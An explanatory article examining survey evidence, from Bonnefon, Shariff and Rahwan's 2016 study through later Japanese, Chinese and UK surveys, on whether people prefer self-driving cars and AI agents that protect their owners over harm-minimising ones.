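# The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles as evidence that people prefer self-protective machines

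## The claim that people prefer machines that protect their owner

The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles is a problem in the ethics and economics of self-driving cars, whose software determines in advance how they behave in a crash. In the standard case, a car carrying one passenger is about to hit ten pedestrians and cannot stop in time. It can keep going and kill them, or swerve and kill the passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) presented this case and several variants to American survey respondents in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which the journal *Science* published in 2016. Respondents tended to approve of the car that swerves but prefer to own the one that does not. This pattern has since become a premise in a wider argument about machines that act for people.

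The case comes from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named. In Foot's version, the driver of a runaway tram must steer onto either a track with five people on it or a track with one. Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, applied the choice to a self-driving car in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his "tunnel problem", a child trips at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

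### The crash rule

A crash rule is the rule by which a self-driving car decides whom to put at risk when it cannot avoid all harm. Even a well-engineered car needs one. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives the example of a car waiting at a traffic light with other vehicles on every side while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Perfect sensors and instant reactions would not get that car out of the way. A passenger may have only a few seconds' warning, so Goodall expected the computer to stay in control. A human driver would improvise, but the computer follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier. Bonnefon and colleagues add that the software must contain some rule for these situations even if they never arise.

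Goodall also sketched how a simple rule might work. For each path open to the car, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability and adds up the results. The car then takes the path with the lowest total. Suppose a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. Driving off the bridge guarantees a severe crash for one vehicle. Hitting the bus head-on means a moderate crash for two. Trying to squeeze past will probably end in a severe crash, with a small chance of no crash. Estimating these probabilities is the hardest technical problem. Setting the severity scores is morally difficult because someone has to decide how much each kind of harm counts, including whether a passenger's death counts for more than a stranger's.

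Most of what follows concerns two kinds of car, which answer that question differently. A **harm-minimising car** saves the greater number, even at the expense of its passengers. The studies call it "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges acts by their total consequences. A **self-protective car** protects its passengers whatever the harm to others. In Millar's tunnel, one person dies either way, so counting lives doesn't settle the choice. If there were ten pedestrians instead, the harm-minimising car would sacrifice its passenger and the self-protective car would hit the pedestrians. A manufacturer could also choose a rule in between, such as one that gives passengers a little extra weight.

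Goodall's picture of a programmer writing the rule fits less well where driving software learns from examples. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a driving model whose training data contained only successful driving. The model had seen no examples of imminent collisions, so when it faced one in simulation it carried on driving as normal, and it often kept accelerating after a crash. The crash behaviour of a car with such software is still fixed before anyone buys it, but nobody chose that behaviour, and a seller could hardly tell a customer which of the two kinds of car it was.

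### Principals, delegates and the social dilemma

A principal is the person for whom a decision is made, and a delegate is the machine or person that makes it. In the standard case, the passenger is the principal and the car is the delegate. The ten pedestrians bear the consequences but had no say in the passenger's choice of delegate.

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever others do, but everyone does worse if everyone acts selfishly. Bonnefon and colleagues point to vaccination as a parallel. Some parents object to compulsory immunisation because they want to spare their own child a small perceived risk, and this raises the risk to other children. Similarly, a passenger would be safer in a self-protective car whatever other people drive, but more people would die on the roads if everyone rode in one than if everyone rode in harm-minimising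 cars. This is a dilemma for everyone only if people share the danger, sometimes riding and sometimes walking. Someone who is never near traffic would lose little if all cars were self-protective.

### The argument in four steps

The wider argument starts from cars and ends with AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks for a user with little supervision. It runs as follows:

1. People say that they want the self-protective machine for themselves.
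2. Faced with a real choice, they would take it.
3. Sellers would therefore supply it, and the more considerate kind would disappear from the market.
4. The same holds for AI agents that negotiate, buy or compete for their users.

Each step can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Surveys can settle the first step if they ask the right questions. A respondent may give different answers when asked which car is more moral, which car they would like other people to have and which car they would buy. The first step depends on how willing people are to buy one car compared with the other. The approval-purchase gap is the difference between how highly people rate a car morally and how willing they say they are to buy it. This gap alone does not establish the first step, because someone might rate the harm-minimising car as far more moral than its rival and be equally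 reluctant to buy either.

The second step concerns buying behaviour. Real buyers also consider price, comfort and running costs, and most will never be in a crash where the rule applies. The crash rule might therefore have no effect on their decision. It might also dominate the decision, because Bonnefon and colleagues expect the emotional force of these cases to give them a weight out of proportion to their rarity. Asking people more questions about hypothetical crashes will not show which of these happens when they buy a car.

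The third step depends as much on firms and the law as on buyers. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that if both kinds of car were on the market, few people would be willing to ride in the harm-minimising kind. But many products survive on a small share of customers. Manufacturers also need to avoid public outrage, and liability is unsettled, including whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of the software over another is to blame for the deaths that follow. If a court held such buyers liable, choosing a self-protective car would carry a financial risk.

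There may also be no such market. A government could impose a mandatory setting, which is one crash rule for all cars, instead of letting each owner choose a personal setting. Millar argued for giving drivers a say, at least in cases like the tunnel. He compared the choice to an end-of-life decision in medicine, which doctors generally leave to the patient. Step 3 depends on a policy like the one he favoured, or at least on manufacturers being free to compete on the crash rule. Under a mandatory setting, the harm-minimising car could be the only one on sale, however selfish its buyers were.

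The fourth step changes the machine, the stakes and the people on the other side. Researchers already study AI agents acting for opposing parties. In *Toolflation* (2026), vendors' agents rewrite the descriptions of software tools, and buyers' agents use those descriptions to choose among the tools. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) has two language models, one as buyer and one as seller, negotiate the prices of real consumer products. In such settings, a user might well want an agent that concedes nothing to the other side.

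Economic theory gives a reason to expect that wish. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) recalls Thomas Schelling's point from 1960 that a bargainer can gain an advantage by sending a delegate with different incentives. The best delegate is often less desperate than the principal to reach agreement. Human delegates have their own preferences, which limits how far a principal can shape them, but software may be easier to shape. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report from Google DeepMind, warns that assistants aligned with their users would give many people a powerful means of pursuing self-interest, free of the social norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain it. The report argues that constraints on such assistants would have to be backed by penalties, because otherwise a provider could give its users an advantage by breaking the rules.

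All this makes step 4 plausible but does not show that users choose such agents. In the same literature, however, the Google DeepMind report describes assistants that pool information to route vehicles around congestion, a case in which serving the user also helps other people. It can also be unclear who the principal is. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks whether an agent should serve its user, the company that built it or some broader purpose. The argument is about machines that protect their owner, so it does not cover an agent that quietly favours its maker.

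### Stated and revealed preference

Much of the dispute over the first two steps concerns the difference between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case. A revealed preference is what they show they prefer through real choices that have consequences for them, an idea the economist Paul Samuelson developed in 1938. Government economists use both because they must put a value on things that nobody sells, such as clean air. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), in *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, cites federal advice that revealed preferences are better evidence, other things equal, because they rest on actual decisions. Sometimes, though, there are no actual decisions to study. Researchers can ask people about an imaginary car, but they cannot observe purchases of a car that no dealer offers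 with a choice of crash rule.

The distinction between what people say and what they do matters more for moral questions. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, asked people to predict whether others would harm someone for money. Participants expected others to be far less willing when the consequences were real than when they were hypothetical, but in the test people inflicted more harm for gain when the harm and the money were real. If car buyers behaved the same way, surveys would understate how self-protective they are. However, a cash reward in a laboratory is a different temptation from a safety feature in a car, so the result is a reason to distrust survey answers but a poor guide to how wrong they are.

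An opinion survey is the cheapest tool and suits step 1. Researchers can ask about machines that do not yet exist, and can separate whether people think a machine is moral from whether they would buy it. But answers shift with the wording and order of the questions, according to the EPA guidelines.

A choice experiment goes further by asking people to choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and features, so that researchers can estimate the value of each feature. Buyers then have to weigh the crash rule against everything else they want. The choices are still hypothetical, so they are open to hypothetical bias, the error that arises when nobody has to pay. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Studies of health choices often found negligible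 bias, while studies of consumer goods and transport commonly found a good deal of it. Many studies found bias in how many people would buy and in the total they would pay, but not in the rate at which they traded one feature against another. For cars, this suggests that a choice experiment is better at estimating the discount that would make up for a disliked crash rule than at predicting how many harm-minimising cars would sell.

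The review also covers an experiment that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. People overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign, but not what they would pay for a voucher. The experimenters' explanation was that people enjoy presenting themselves in a good light. Choosing a harm-minimising car also has an ethical side, so stated demand for one may exceed real demand.

In a game with real money, participants' choices affect how much they earn, and selfish choices earn them more. This evidence is closer to step 2, although small sums stand in for lives and the players know that researchers are watching. Levitt and List (2007), in *What do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World*, warn that laboratory games can overstate or understate people's concern for others. A game can show that people will program a machine to favour themselves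 under given conditions, but how often they would do so elsewhere remains open.

For step 3, researchers can use formal models to work out which cars would survive, given assumptions about what buyers value and what firms may do. They can prove that the harm-minimising car would vanish if those assumptions held, which is useful because intuition about markets is often wrong. Other evidence is needed to show whether real buyers and firms fit the assumptions.

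Market data come closest to settling steps 2 and 3, but they also need interpretation. Where nobody sells the feature by itself, economists look at related markets, such as purchases of ordinary vehicles, and try to separate the feature's value from that of the whole product. The EPA guidelines list the assumptions behind such estimates, among them that buyers have stable preferences and all the relevant information. They also describe how one purchase can serve several purposes, as when people buy bottled water because it is safer and tastes better to them. Similarly, a family may buy a large car for protection, boot space or both. Buyers also act on the risks they perceive, and people tend to overestimate risks that are very small or unfamiliar. For step 4, the corresponding data would be records of people choosing, instructing and paying for AI agents that make gains by leaving someone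 else worse off.

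## The 2016 surveys: approving of one car and preferring to buy another

The finding comes from six online surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran between June and November 2015. They recruited 1,928 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each 25 cents. Respondents read about a crash that a car could not avoid, answered questions about it and finished with an easy check question, such as how many pedestrians were on the road. The researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong, typically about a tenth of the sample.

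### Moral approval

In Study 1, 182 respondents considered the standard case of one passenger and ten pedestrians, and 76% said that sacrificing the passenger was the more moral outcome (95% confidence interval 69% to 82%). They then marked the most moral way to program the car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85.

Respondents were less sure that manufacturers would build such cars. Only 67% expected it, and the median rating for how cars would behave was 70. An early version of the paper gives average ratings, before any exclusions, for a survey of the same design. These are 74 for what is moral and 58 for what respondents expected, when converted to the 0 to 100 scale. The average of 74 is lower than the median of 85 because a minority answered well towards the protective end.

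Approval depended on the number of people saved. In study 2, 451 respondents judged cases in which sacrificing the passenger would save between 1 and 100 pedestrians. When it would save only one, 23% approved on average. Approval was strong when it would save five or more, and at its highest matched the 76% found in study 1. So respondents generally approved of sacrificing the passenger only when this saved lives overall.

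Respondents also made the same moral judgment when they imagined themselves in the car. In the early version of study 1, half pictured themselves as the passenger and half pictured a stranger of their own sex, and their answers did not detectably differ. In study 3, 259 respondents imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. They rated the sacrifice as less moral with a family member aboard than when riding alone, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale, with a confidence interval of 54 to 66.

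Family ties also affect moral choices that do not involve cars. The Panda's Thumb's *Trolley problem, again* (2016), a blog post about the surveys, compares them with research by the psychologist April Bleske-Rechek. She found that people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save five the more closely they are related to that person. Some of what looks like self-protection in the surveys may therefore be protection of relatives, which most people would not call selfish, though it harms the pedestrians just as much.

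### Willingness to buy

Study 3 also contains the most direct evidence on buying. Respondents rated, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to buy a car that minimised casualties and how likely they would be to buy one that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. With a family member aboard, the median rating was 19 for the harm-minimising car and 50 for the self-protective one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

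Because respondents rated both cars, this result bears directly on step 1 of the wider argument. Many people didn't want a self-driving car of any kind. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) cites an American Automobile Association poll in which 78% of Americans said they would be afraid to ride in one. Part of the approval-purchase gap in study 3 must come from this general reluctance, so the 31-point difference between the two cars is a better measure of the crash rule's effect.

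Bonnefon and colleagues call the likelihood of buying even the preferred car low. Its median rating of 50 is the middle of the scale, where people with no firm opinion tend to settle. Science News nevertheless reported that most respondents who rated pedestrian-protecting cars as more moral wanted passenger-protecting cars for themselves. The two medians cannot establish this because they do not show how many people rated one car above the other. Someone who rates the self-protective car at 50 and the harm-minimising car at 19 may also intend to buy neither.

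The result may also depend on who is in the car. Bonnefon and colleagues give the purchase medians for the family case in their text, but they show the answers of people who imagined riding alone only in a chart. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, reads the chart as showing that this group slightly preferred the harm-minimising car. If Kahl is right, the preference for self-protection disappears when a single passenger is set against a group of pedestrians, which is the case that made the problem famous.

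The slight difference between the two averages among people who imagined riding alone could easily be chance, because that group had only about 86 people if the three groups were of equal size. Even so, the result counts against any claim that study 3 found a general preference for the self-protective car, since the evidence for that preference is strong when a relative is aboard and absent or unclear when the rider is alone.

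Kahl adds that cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so most journeys are solo. But buyers may not have a solo journey in mind when they choose a car. Someone who usually commutes alone but drives a child to school on Fridays may well think of the child. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper for students, notes that respondents were more likely to buy the protective car if they imagined a family member in it. Which result applies to real buyers therefore depends on whom they imagine in the car, and in study 3 the researchers told respondents whom to imagine.

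Kahl also points out that the sacrifice becomes less likely as the number of passengers rises. A harm-minimising car with four people aboard would sacrifice them only to save more than four others. Parents who fear for a full car are worrying about the rarest form of an already rare event, although nothing in the survey would have alerted them to this.

### Dividing 100 points

The claim that people want *others* to have harm-minimising cars rests mainly on study 4, in which 267 respondents divided 100 points among several crash rules. They did this three times, to rate how moral each rule was, how comfortable they would be with it in other cars, and how likely they would be to buy a car that followed it. The relevant rule was to swerve whenever people were in the way. When swerving would kill the passenger and save ten pedestrians, this rule received a median of 50 points for morality, 50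 for other people's cars and 33 for the respondent's own.

The meaning of 33 points depends on how many rules shared the 100. The method section of the early version describes three: always stay on course, always swerve, and choose between the two at random. An even split among three rules gives each about 33 points, so the median buyer may have had no preference.

The 33 points for the swerving car could also reflect a clear preference for self-protection. The instructions gave the example of someone who would never buy the random car but was torn between the other two, and who should give those two 50 points each. A respondent who ruled out the random car in this way and gave 33 points to the swerving car would have given 67 to the car that stayed on course. The published text does not report the points for the other two rules, so readers cannot tell which interpretation is correct. The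 50 points for morality are also ambiguous, because they could come from people who rejected the random rule and were undecided between the others.

Bonnefon and colleagues report that respondents gave the swerving car significantly fewer purchase points when it killed its passenger than when it killed a bystander to save ten (p < 0.001). This shows that respondents disliked a rule more when they would be its victim, but it does not compare the harm-minimising car with the self-protective one.

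The comparison still rules out a dislike of drastic action as the reason people choose the self-protective car, which in the standard case is also the car that stays on course. Respondents gave many points to the car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten, including when they were choosing a car for themselves, so they objected to being the person killed rather than to swerving.

The early version reports a weaker result on the difference between one's own car and other people's. In the combined cases with one and ten pedestrians, respondents gave the passenger-sacrificing rule more points for other people's cars than for their own (p = 0.03). If people made no such distinction, a difference at least that large would still appear about three times in a hundred. The groups were also small. The researchers randomly assigned the 310 respondents to four versions of the story, which would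 put about 78 in the one where a passenger dies to save ten pedestrians.

In their abstract, the researchers say that people would like others to buy harm-minimising cars. But they asked respondents how comfortable they would be with having each kind of car on the roads in their part of the world, and being comfortable with a product is weaker than wanting other people to buy it. Respondents could also favour harm-minimising cars on the roads without any concern for strangers, since anyone who walks near traffic is safer if other people's cars spare pedestrians. A purely self-interested person would want a protective car for themselves and harm-minimising cars for everyone else. Later experiments had respondents take a pedestrian's viewpoint, which none of these six surveys did.

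### Laws and regulated cars

A social dilemma is often a reason for regulation, so the last two surveys tested whether people would accept it. In study 5, 376 respondents considered scenarios in which a human driver or a computer could sacrifice the person in the car to save one pedestrian or ten. They rated the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human or a computer made it, with a median rating of 70. They then rated how acceptable a law requiring the sacrifice would be.

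Support for such a law stayed below the midpoint of the 0 to 100 scale in every version. It was highest for computers that saved ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46. Respondents were more willing to apply the law to computers than to human drivers (p < 0.002), which may seem encouraging to a regulator of self-driving cars.

The early version gives a reason for doubt. The difference between computers and human drivers was large among people who pictured someone else in the car, but not significant among those who pictured themselves. So people may be more willing to regulate a machine when they are not its passenger. This is only suggestive, because the researchers analysed each group separately and did not report a significant difference between the two groups.

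In Study 6, 393 respondents imagined riding alone, with an unspecified family member or with their own child. They rated whether the government had a duty to enforce rules that minimise casualties, and whether they would consider buying a self-driving car with and without such rules. Support for regulation was highest among those who imagined riding alone, but even in that group its confidence interval was 36 to 48. The median likelihood of buying was 21 for a regulated car and 59 for an unregulated one.

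The 38-point gap is the largest in the six surveys, but it has at least two possible causes. Respondents may dislike a rule that could kill them, or they may dislike the government dictating how their car behaves. In Study 5, respondents also opposed a law requiring human drivers to make a sacrifice they considered moral, which suggests that dislike of compulsion matters. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to ask about four cars, with each of the two crash rules set once by the government and once by the manufacturer or owner.

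A rough comparison between surveys suggests that people were reluctant to buy mainly because they disliked the harm-minimising rule itself, rather than government compulsion. The harm-minimising car scored 19 in study 3, which did not mention the government, and the regulated car scored 21 in study 6. If compulsion had put many people off, the regulated car should have scored noticeably lower. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two studies had different respondents. The 19 also came from people who imagined a relative aboard, while some in study 6 imagined riding alone.

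The score of 59 is also hard to interpret, because the question was about a car under "no such regulation" and did not specify how that car would behave in a crash. Some respondents may have assumed that it would protect them, while others may have expected to choose the rule themselves or may not have thought about it. The 59 is therefore not a measure of demand for self-protective cars. The closest measure is the 50 in study 3.

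Based on these results, Bonnefon and colleagues warned that if a mandatory harm-minimising setting put buyers off, people would drive ordinary cars for longer. They cited an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents, so the deaths caused by a delay could outnumber the lives the rule saved. The reasoning is sound, but the length of the delay is unknown, because ratings of 21 and 59 are a poor guide to how many cars would sell, or when.

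### Imaginary purchases and certain deaths

Respondents did not buy anything, and the purchase questions did not include a price. This invites hypothetical bias, which could work in either direction. Respondents may have rated the harm-minimising car more highly because they wanted to appear considerate. But they had also just imagined their own death or a relative's, and the only feature of the car described to them was its part in that death, which may have lowered its ratings. Later purchase surveys that included prices give a better idea of how much the crash rule matters compared with a car's other features.

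The stories also treated every outcome as certain, whereas real software would have to work with probabilities. In one version, the respondent is the only passenger in a car travelling at the speed limit when a pedestrian appears ahead. Swerving into a barrier will kill the passenger and leave the pedestrian unharmed, and staying on course will do the reverse. Kahl quotes an engineer who works on self-driving cars as saying that the answer is almost always to brake hard, because the car has better control when braking than when swerving and has better information about what is directly ahead.

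The harm-minimising car is probably less attractive when its owner's death is certain. A car that will kill its owner in a given situation is frightening, but one that sometimes exposes its owner to slightly more risk is doing what careful drivers already do when they leave extra room for a cyclist. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios had no uncertainty, and they raise the case of a car that could avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall. The car's passenger would be more likely to survive the impact than the motorcyclist, so swerving would replace a large risk to the motorcyclist with a small one to the passenger. A buyer might accept a car programmed to swerve in that case and still reject the one described in the surveys.

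The surveys also offered buyers only extremes. In study 3, the alternative to minimising casualties was protecting the passengers even if 20 people would die. In their 2017 article, Shariff and colleagues define a self-protective car more moderately, as one that places extra weight on its passengers' safety. Many people might have preferred such a car to either extreme, but the purchase questions gave them no way to say so.

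The sample raises a smaller concern. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily represent the US population, but argue that experiments on moral judgment have produced robust results with them. They add that no published Mechanical Turk study had used these stories before, so respondents were unlikely to have practised answers. The median age was 30 or 31 in the three surveys described in the early version. Younger people and men were consistently more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, and the published analyses adjust for age and sex. A sample this young probably overstates interest in both kinds of car, but it is harder to say whether it also distorts the preference between them. Surveys of US residents alone also cannot show how people elsewhere would choose.

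The researchers describe the difference between regulated and unregulated cars as huge in statistical terms, but they caution that it reflects public feeling at the very start of a new issue and may not persist. The argument about AI agents depends on a lasting fact about what people want from machines that act for them. Six surveys within six months, about a product that nobody could yet buy, cannot establish such a fact.

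### Proposals for closing the gap

*Science* published the paper alongside a commentary by Joshua Greene, a psychologist who studies moral judgment. In a passage that The Panda's Thumb quotes, Greene predicts that people will criticise manufacturers of harm-minimising cars for being willing to kill their own customers, and manufacturers of self-protective cars for devaluing other lives and causing extra deaths. His prediction complicates step 3 of the argument, because a seller who supplied what buyers prefer would still face public anger.

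Greene also called for moral theories precise enough for engineers to turn into software. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher and cofounder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, doubted that anyone could produce them. In the center's *Driverless Cars*, he predicted a messy settlement among drivers who refuse to buy dangerous cars, manufacturers who need sales, regulators who look for defects and insurers who set premiums. Callahan added insurers to the groups that Bonnefon and colleagues had said might decide, which were consumers, manufacturers and government. Insurers matter because high premiums could deter people from buying even a car they find morally appealing.

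Shariff and colleagues returned to the problem in 2017. They describe people as torn between their roles as citizens, who want cars to save the greater number, and as consumers, who want cars that protect them. They propose making owners feel both safe and virtuous.

Shariff and colleagues would emphasise absolute risk to make people feel safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary driver's yearly risk of death is 100 in a million, that a self-protective car would reduce it to 10, and that the harm-minimising rule would raise that to 11. People who think only about the added risk see a car that might kill them, but if they compared 11 with 100, they would see that it is far safer than their present car.

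This might persuade someone to give up an ordinary car, but not a buyer who could have the self-protective car instead, because 10 is still less than 11. The proposal therefore suits a mandatory setting, where buyers choose between a harm-minimising car and an ordinary one. If owners could choose their own setting, an accurate account of the risks would still favour self-protection, though by a margin so small that many buyers might ignore it.

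Shariff and colleagues suggest making owners of autonomous cars feel virtuous, as the Toyota Prius did with a distinctive shape that lets owners of the hybrid show their concern for the environment. Such signalling works only when other people can see it. They warn that green marketing can put off people who oppose the environmental movement, but they expect less resistance to a car that stands for safety and less congestion.

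But these virtues belong to self-driving cars in general, so the owner of a self-protective car could claim credit for all of them. Kahl's version of the idea fits the problem better, because harm-minimising cars specifically would signal their owners' ethical commitment. A crash rule is invisible software, so a manufacturer would have to advertise it with a badge or a distinctive design. Neither article reports testing whether people would pay for such a signal.

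In a later book chapter, *The moral psychology of AI and the ethical opt-out problem*, the same three researchers used the term "ethical opt-out" for the wider problem of people refusing to use a machine because they disapprove of the ethics built into it. Even a perfect moral program does no good if people won't use the machine. The choice here is between a self-driving car and none, rather than between two self-driving cars. Study 6 fits this idea well, since its respondents were much less willing to buy once the rule was compulsory. But opting out is weaker support for the claim about markets, because someone who keeps an old car has rejected the harm-minimising car without buying a self-protective one.

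In *The moral psychology of artificial intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) look beyond cars and describe machines that serve as "moral proxies", which people can use to carry out or disguise questionable treatment of others. On this view, a machine may carry out people's selfish preferences and also make them more willing to behave selfishly, because they can leave the act to software. The 2016 surveys offer little evidence on whether machines have this second effect. In study 5, respondents judged a sacrifice about equally moral whether a driver or a computer made it, but nobody asked them whether they would find it easier to let a computer kill ten pedestrians than to do it themselves.

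## Later surveys that asked which car people would buy and at what price

A Japanese survey from March 2017 comes closest to directly replicating the 2016 purchase question. Morita and Managi (2019), in *Causes of Social Dilemma*, reused the scenario from the study in which respondents rated both cars. A car on a bridge is about to hit ten pedestrians and can spare them only by plunging into the river. A third of the respondents imagined riding alone, a third with a coworker or acquaintance and a third with a family member. They marked on scales from 0 to 100 which action was more moral, how likely they were to buy a harm-minimising car and how likely they were to buy a self-protective one. The analysis covers 14,829 people who had expressed at least a weak intention to buy a self-driving car.

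On average, respondents leaned towards judging it more moral to sacrifice the passengers, with a rating of 59. Their average likelihood of buying was 38.8 for the harm-minimising car and 41.9 for the self-protective one. In a sample this large, a 3-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is far smaller than the 31-point difference between the medians in the 2016 family case. It is also small compared with the variation between respondents, whose individual differences had a standard deviation of about 45 points.

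About 37% of respondents rated the self-protective car higher, 32% rated the harm-minimising car higher and 31% rated the two equally. More than half of those who rated them equally gave both cars zero. Morita and Managi also compared each person's moral rating with the same person's purchase ratings, which readers cannot do with the medians published in 2016. Among the 6,441 people who thought the sacrifice more moral and preferred one car to the other, 61% preferred the harm-minimising car and 39% the self-protective one. About one in six of all respondents thought the sacrifice more moral but preferred the self-protective car.

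In their article *Autonomous vehicles*, Morita and Managi (2020) conclude that people tend not to want to buy "moral" cars. The low ratings for these cars support this conclusion, but respondents were hardly keener on the self-protective car.

The preference again depended on who was in the car. Morita's doctoral thesis, *Consumers' Evaluation of Japan's Resource Policies* (2020), analyses about 9,450 respondents from the same survey. Its estimates imply that people who imagined riding alone preferred the harm-minimising car by about 2 points, while those who imagined riding with a family member preferred the self-protective car by about 7. Kahl saw the same pattern in the 2016 chart, but each group there had only about 86 people, compared with more than 3,000 in the thesis.

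The survey is also relevant to Shariff and colleagues' proposal to reassure buyers by stressing how much safer self-driving cars would make them. Morita and Managi asked respondents whether accidents would rise or fall if every car drove itself. Among respondents who imagined a family member aboard, those who expected accidents to rise sharply favoured the two cars almost equally. Those who expected a sharp fall favoured the self-protective car by about 14 points, even though they rated the sacrifice as slightly more moral.

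Morita and Managi suggest that people who trust the software may believe a harm-minimising car really would sacrifice them, or may expect such crashes to be so rare that choosing the self-protective car seems harmless. From either explanation, they infer that safer cars could make the dilemma worse. Their evidence is a correlation in a single survey, and all the personal characteristics they measured, including trust, together explain only about 7% of the variation in preferences. The result does fit the earlier point that knowing the risks accurately gives nobody a reason to give up the self-protective car if it is on sale.

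### Two surveys in China

Liu and Liu (2021), in *Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles?*, found a clearer preference for self-protection among 580 participants. Participants reported a stronger intention to use the self-protective car than the utilitarian one, saw more benefit in it and were willing to pay a higher premium for it. However, their ratings of how morally right the cars' decisions were, and how morally right it was to adopt each car, did not differ significantly between the two.

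Liu and Liu's survey supports the first step of the argument, that people say they want the self-protective car for themselves. It does not reproduce the conflict between conscience and self-interest found in 2016, because its participants did not think the harm-minimising car was morally better. They also had little intention of adopting either car, and Liu and Liu conclude that this general reluctance is a more pressing problem than the choice of crash rule.

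Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about a car with failed brakes carrying one passenger towards five pedestrians. For each of four crash rules, respondents said whether they would design a car that way and whether they would buy it. For the harm-minimising rule, 56% would design such a car and 44% would buy it. For the self-protective rule, the figures were 39% and 42%. Respondents were less favourable to the harm-minimising car as buyers than as designers, but they were no more willing to buy the self-protective car than the harm-minimising one. The small difference between the two purchase figures was not statistically significant.

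The most popular rule by far was one Sui calls a hybrid, which protects the owner whenever the owner's life is at stake and saves the greater number when only pedestrians are in danger. Among respondents, 84% would design a car that followed this rule, 77% would buy one, and 69% chose the rule when they had to pick one of the four. Sui interprets the hybrid's popularity as a wish to balance self-preservation with concern for others, and the low figures for the self-protective car as a rejection of egoism.

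A less flattering reading is that many respondents seem willing to buy a car that puts them first, provided that it shows some consideration for other people when they are not at risk themselves. In the crash described to respondents, the hybrid and the self-protective car both kill five pedestrians to save their owner. But the survey described the self-protective rule as directly sacrificing pedestrians, while the hybrid came with a second clause about saving the many, which put the owner at no extra risk. The hybrid also came last in a fixed order, which may have added to its appeal.

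### A choice of rules in the UK and Japan

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK in spring 2021 and 346 in Japan the following winter. They asked respondents to imagine that in ten years self-driving cars would be safer than ordinary cars and cost the same, and then to choose the crash rule they would want in a car they were buying. The options were to save the greater number, always save the occupants, always save the pedestrians, or pick at random between occupants and pedestrians.

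The first two options are the harm-minimising and self-protective cars. The car that always saves pedestrians puts its passengers at greater risk than either, because it would sacrifice a full car of passengers to save one pedestrian. None of the 2016 purchase questions offered such a car as a separate choice.

After several more questions, respondents chose the single rule that all cars should follow. In the UK, 55.3% wanted all cars to save the most lives. Fewer, 45.7%, would choose such a car for themselves, but it was still the most popular choice. Only 23.4% chose the self-protective car, the same share as chose the car that always saves pedestrians.

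In Japan, 54.6% of respondents wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 56.9% would buy such a car. Another 24.6% would buy the harm-minimising car and 15.6% the self-protective one. About four in five Japanese respondents, and more than two-thirds of those in the UK, chose a car that would sacrifice them in some circumstances.

The order of the questions may have narrowed the difference between moral and purchase answers. Respondents chose a car to buy before they gave a moral opinion, so some may have adjusted the second answer to match the first. But Takaguchi and colleagues reminded respondents before the moral question that they might be either occupants or pedestrians, which would tend to widen the difference. They also say the wording may have led people towards answers that seemed socially desirable.

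When respondents imagined a young family member who would often be a passenger, the share choosing the self-protective car rose markedly, to 57% in the UK and 40% in Japan. The share fell when they imagined a relative who would often be a pedestrian. The usual claim that buyers prefer self-protective cars was therefore true of UK respondents only when they imagined a young relative in the car. Most Japanese respondents rejected the self-protective car even then.

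### How a choice experiment puts a price on a crash rule

These percentages show which car people prefer but not how strongly. A choice experiment lets researchers estimate the strength of that preference from the choices people make, without asking anyone to name a price.

Morita used the method to value automation itself. Respondents imagined buying a petrol car and chose eight times between two sets of optional extras, or refused both. Each set combined a level of automation and a type of engine with a price between 100,000 and 600,000 yen, and none included a crash rule. A statistical model weights each feature by how much it raises the chance that someone picks an option, and weights price by how much each extra yen lowers that chance. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price gives the feature's value in yen. For the average respondent, full automation in a petrol car was worth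 about 442,000 yen, or roughly $3,900.

Takaguchi and colleagues did include it. Their respondents chose between pairs of self-driving cars that differed only in crash rule and price, with prices of £15,000, £19,000 and £23,000 or the equivalent in yen. The model compares two cars, A and B, as follows:

advantage of A = (price of B − price of A) + (value of A's rule − value of B's rule)

Prices are in thousands of pounds. The harm-minimising rule has a value of zero, so the value of any other rule is the price change that would offset switching to it. If A's advantage is zero, a respondent is equally likely to choose either car. As the advantage grows, the probability of choosing A approaches 1. Some people choose more consistently than others, so the model also estimates how sharply each person's choices respond to the advantage.

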